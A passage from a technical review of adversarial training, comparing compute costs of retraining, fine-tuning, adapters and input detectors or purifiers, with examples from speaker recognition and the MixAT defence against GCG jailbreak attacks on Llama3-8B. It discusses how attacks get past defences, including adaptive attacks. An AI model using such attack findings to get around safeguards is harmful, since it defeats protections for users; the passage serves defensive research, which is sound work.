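|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, from two PGD steps to seven | 2.5 times | Robust accuracy from 16.5% to 22.5%, clean accuracy from 67.9% to 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, from FGSM to seven PGD steps | 5.7 times | Robust accuracy from 46.1% to 50.7% |
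| Llama3-8B, from MixAT to MixAT + GCG | 7.7 times | Requests broken by at least one attack from 25% to 15% |

The first two gains were measured against the kind of attack used in training. This is partly true of the third, because GCG was one of the test attacks. The third gain amounts to four fewer successful attacks on 40 requests. None of the three shows that more computation protects against a different kind of attack.

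A defender can also use more computation to train a larger network. Shafahi and colleagues used a larger network and a larger batch for one free-training run, and accuracy under PGD20 rose from 46.31% to 48.03%, a gain they attribute to both changes. In tests on language models by Howe and colleagues, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did.

### New weights or a new architecture

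The protection gained from adversarial training is in the model's weights, so a new model trained from scratch starts without it. The developer can reuse the code, the clean data and probably most of the settings. Old adversarial examples are less useful, because the training attack is meant to find the weaknesses of the current model.

Old adversarial examples become less useful as the model changes. Perturbations stored from the previous epoch work as starting points because one epoch changes the weights only a little. The best evidence for larger changes comes from the MixAT test, in which attacks made in advance on the original model protected much less well, even though both models had the same architecture and starting weights. A new architecture would probably make old attacks even less useful.

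Rewordings of harmful requests are easier to reuse than continuous perturbations because any language model can take them as input. Generating them cost less than a dollar per MixAT run. The perturbations have to be recomputed because they are specific to one model's embeddings.

MixAT doesn't change all of a model's weights. It trains an adapter, two small matrices A and B whose product is added to an existing weight matrix W₀:

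W = W₀ + λAB

For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 entries and an adapter of rank 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. The defence therefore takes little storage and is easy to remove, but it may not work on another model, because the adapter fits only matrices of the same shape and was trained to correct one particular W₀.

A developer can adjust the defence without retraining by changing the factor λ. Dékány and colleagues varied it from 0, which restores the original model, to 1.5. Attack success fell as λ rose, but above 1 the model refused many more harmless requests. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. A developer who finds a model too cautious can lower λ and test again, which takes far less compute than another training run.

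More often, a model keeps its architecture but receives further training. Ordinary fine-tuning contains no attack, so nothing in its loss preserves robustness. Catastrophic overfitting shows that robustness can disappear within one epoch. Wong and colleagues' networks still classified 85% to 86% of clean images correctly after this collapse, so clean accuracy can't be used to detect it. Those networks were training on FGSM examples, so the figures don't measure how much robustness ordinary fine-tuning destroys. Even so, a developer should run a multi-step attack after every update. Wong and colleagues monitored PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images, which adds little computation.

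### New data, new speakers and the question of labels

New data sometimes requires a change in the architecture. HAT's network has one output for each of its 251 speakers, so adding a speaker requires a new output and more training. If ten new speakers each contributed as many recordings as an existing speaker, the training set would grow by 4%. Repeating the full training would then take 4% more computation than the first run, for a total equivalent to about 2,500 ordinary epochs on the original data. Ten more epochs of HAT training would take the equivalent of about 125. This shorter run would have to include old speakers as well as new ones, because a network trained only on new classes tends to forget the others.

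Many speaker-recognition systems can, by design, add new speakers without retraining. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, describe a separate enrolment stage, in which the system computes and stores a feature vector for each new speaker. It then recognises speakers by comparing recordings with the stored vectors. It is an open question whether HAT would also protect speakers enrolled this way. Pal and colleagues tested only the 251 speakers in the training set and left speaker verification to future work.

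Adversarial training is slow because computing the perturbations takes time. Lan and colleagues also argue that it is slow because someone has to label every adversarial example by hand, but this is wrong for the methods in their field. These methods start from a recording already labelled with its speaker, add a perturbation too small to change who is speaking, and keep the label. HAT's loss uses the same y for the clean and the perturbed recording, and so do PGD training and feature scattering.

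Manual labels may also be necessary when the developer collects attacks from real use and doesn't know the correct answer, or when a change is large enough to alter the meaning, as when a reworded harmful request becomes harmless. Lan and colleagues recommend virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels because it penalises changes in the model's prediction, much as TRADES does. This method helps when the original recordings are unlabelled, but it isn't necessary for perturbed copies of labelled recordings.

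### A new attack

When someone discovers a new attack, the developer can start retraining from the existing weights. The old attacks are also still useful, because the model must continue to resist them. The computation needed for retraining depends on how much the new attack requires and how the developer combines it with the others.

Suppose every attack takes ten steps. Training on examples from all n known attacks requires 11n passes per batch, or 55 for five attacks. Choosing one attack at random for each batch requires 11 passes, regardless of the number of attacks. If the five attacks appear one after another and the developer retrains from scratch each time, training on all known attacks requires 11 + 22 + 33 + 44 + 55 = 165 passes per batch, summed over the five runs, while random choice requires 55. But random choice gives the model fewer examples of each attack. Tramèr and colleagues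 encountered this drawback when they added a third fixed network to ensemble training.

A single compute-intensive attack can account for most of the training compute, as GCG did for MixAT even though it made up only a tenth of the mix. Training on a new attack may also fail to help, as Chen and colleagues found with Kenansville, a signal-processing attack on speech.

Fine-tuning the existing model takes less compute than starting again. At HAT's rate, ten epochs of fine-tuning take as much compute as 120 ordinary epochs, compared with 2,400 for training from scratch. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues combined this approach, known as continual robust training, with their penalty on logit distances. The penalty applies before the next attack is known, so it may reduce the damage before retraining, but the model still needs to be retrained.

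Wen and colleagues consider it infeasible to add every unknown attack to the training set. Adding attacks is expensive, and a developer can't generate examples of an attack that nobody has described yet.

### Detection and purification

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and check or clean its inputs. A detector rejects inputs that look adversarial, and a purifier tries to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the model. Lan and colleagues call these defences passive. In their small sample of eight speaker-recognition defences from seven papers, six were passive. The researchers attribute this to adversarial training being specific to one model, while a passive defence can work with any system.

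The methods work in quite different ways:

- **A separate detection network** learns to tell clean recordings from adversarial ones. In its designers' tests it recognised 99.83% of the adversarial recordings.
- **Resynthesis** passes the recording through a neural vocoder, a network that generates speech, and compares the system's scores before and after. A large change suggests an attack. Its detection accuracy was 99.76%.
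- **Voting** adds random variations to the recording and lets the results for all the versions decide.
- **Smoothing** replaces each value with an average or median of its neighbours.

High detection rates are weak evidence that a defence works unless it has been tested against an attacker who knows about it. Only two of the seven papers included such a test. The first tested a purifier built from self-supervised speech models. Without the purifier, the attack raised the equal error rate (the error rate when false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal) from 8.87% to 66.02%. The purifier lowered it to 22.94% when the attacker ignored the defence, but only to 40.69% when the attacker took it into account. Chen and colleagues reported similarly poor results for median smoothing against adapted attacks.

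Passive defences can also need retraining. The separate detection network was trained on examples of particular attacks and recognised others only "to a certain extent", so a new attack may require new training, although the detector can be much smaller than the model it protects. Resynthesis, voting and smoothing use no attack examples.

Adversarial training did better than smoothing in the one direct comparison where Lan and colleagues report both figures. It raised the accuracy of a system for detecting fake speech from 37.06% under PGD to 98.60%, while smoothing raised accuracy from 48.32% to 93.95%. But a paper proposing a purification network reports that the network outperformed adversarial training. Neither comparison used an adaptive attack. This omission favours the purifier more than the trained model, because ordinary white-box PGD already makes full use of the trained model's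 weights.

### Retraining or paying per query

Adversarial training adds no computation when the model is used, whereas a detector or purifier runs on every query. None of the work Lan and colleagues reviewed reports how long the defence takes, so a comparison must rely on assumptions.

Adversarial training adds a cost R each time the model is updated, and a passive defence adds a cost c to each query. The added costs are equal when the model receives R/c queries between updates. With fewer queries, the passive defence is cheaper.

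HAT's training set has roughly 25,650 recordings. Over 200 epochs, HAT takes 2,200 more passes per recording than ordinary training, or 56 million in total. If a forward pass alone costs a third of a full pass, R equals about 169 million forward passes. The break-even points are then:

| Passive defence | Full retraining (200 epochs) | Fine-tuning (10 epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector as large as the model, one extra run per query | 169 million queries | 8.5 million queries |
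| Voting with 20 variations, 20 extra runs per query | 8.5 million queries | 420,000 queries |

A service with a million queries a day and a monthly update handles 30 million queries between updates. At that volume, the detector takes less compute than full HAT retraining but more than ten epochs of fine-tuning, and voting takes the most. With weekly updates, and so 7 million queries between them, both passive defences would take less compute than full retraining.

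The same calculation can be done in dollars for a language model. Adversarially training Llama3-8B with MixAT cost $8.30. If a filter that screens each prompt costs $10 per million queries, MixAT breaks even with it at 830,000 queries, and the version with GCG at 6.4 million. At these prices, a busy service would recover the cost of adversarial training within days, and needless refusals could easily matter more than the cost of computing.

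Both examples compare costs as if the defences gave equal protection. Detection and adversarial training fail against different attacks, and a service can use both. It then spends R on every update and c on every query, which makes sense only if the second defence stops enough of the attacks that get past the first.
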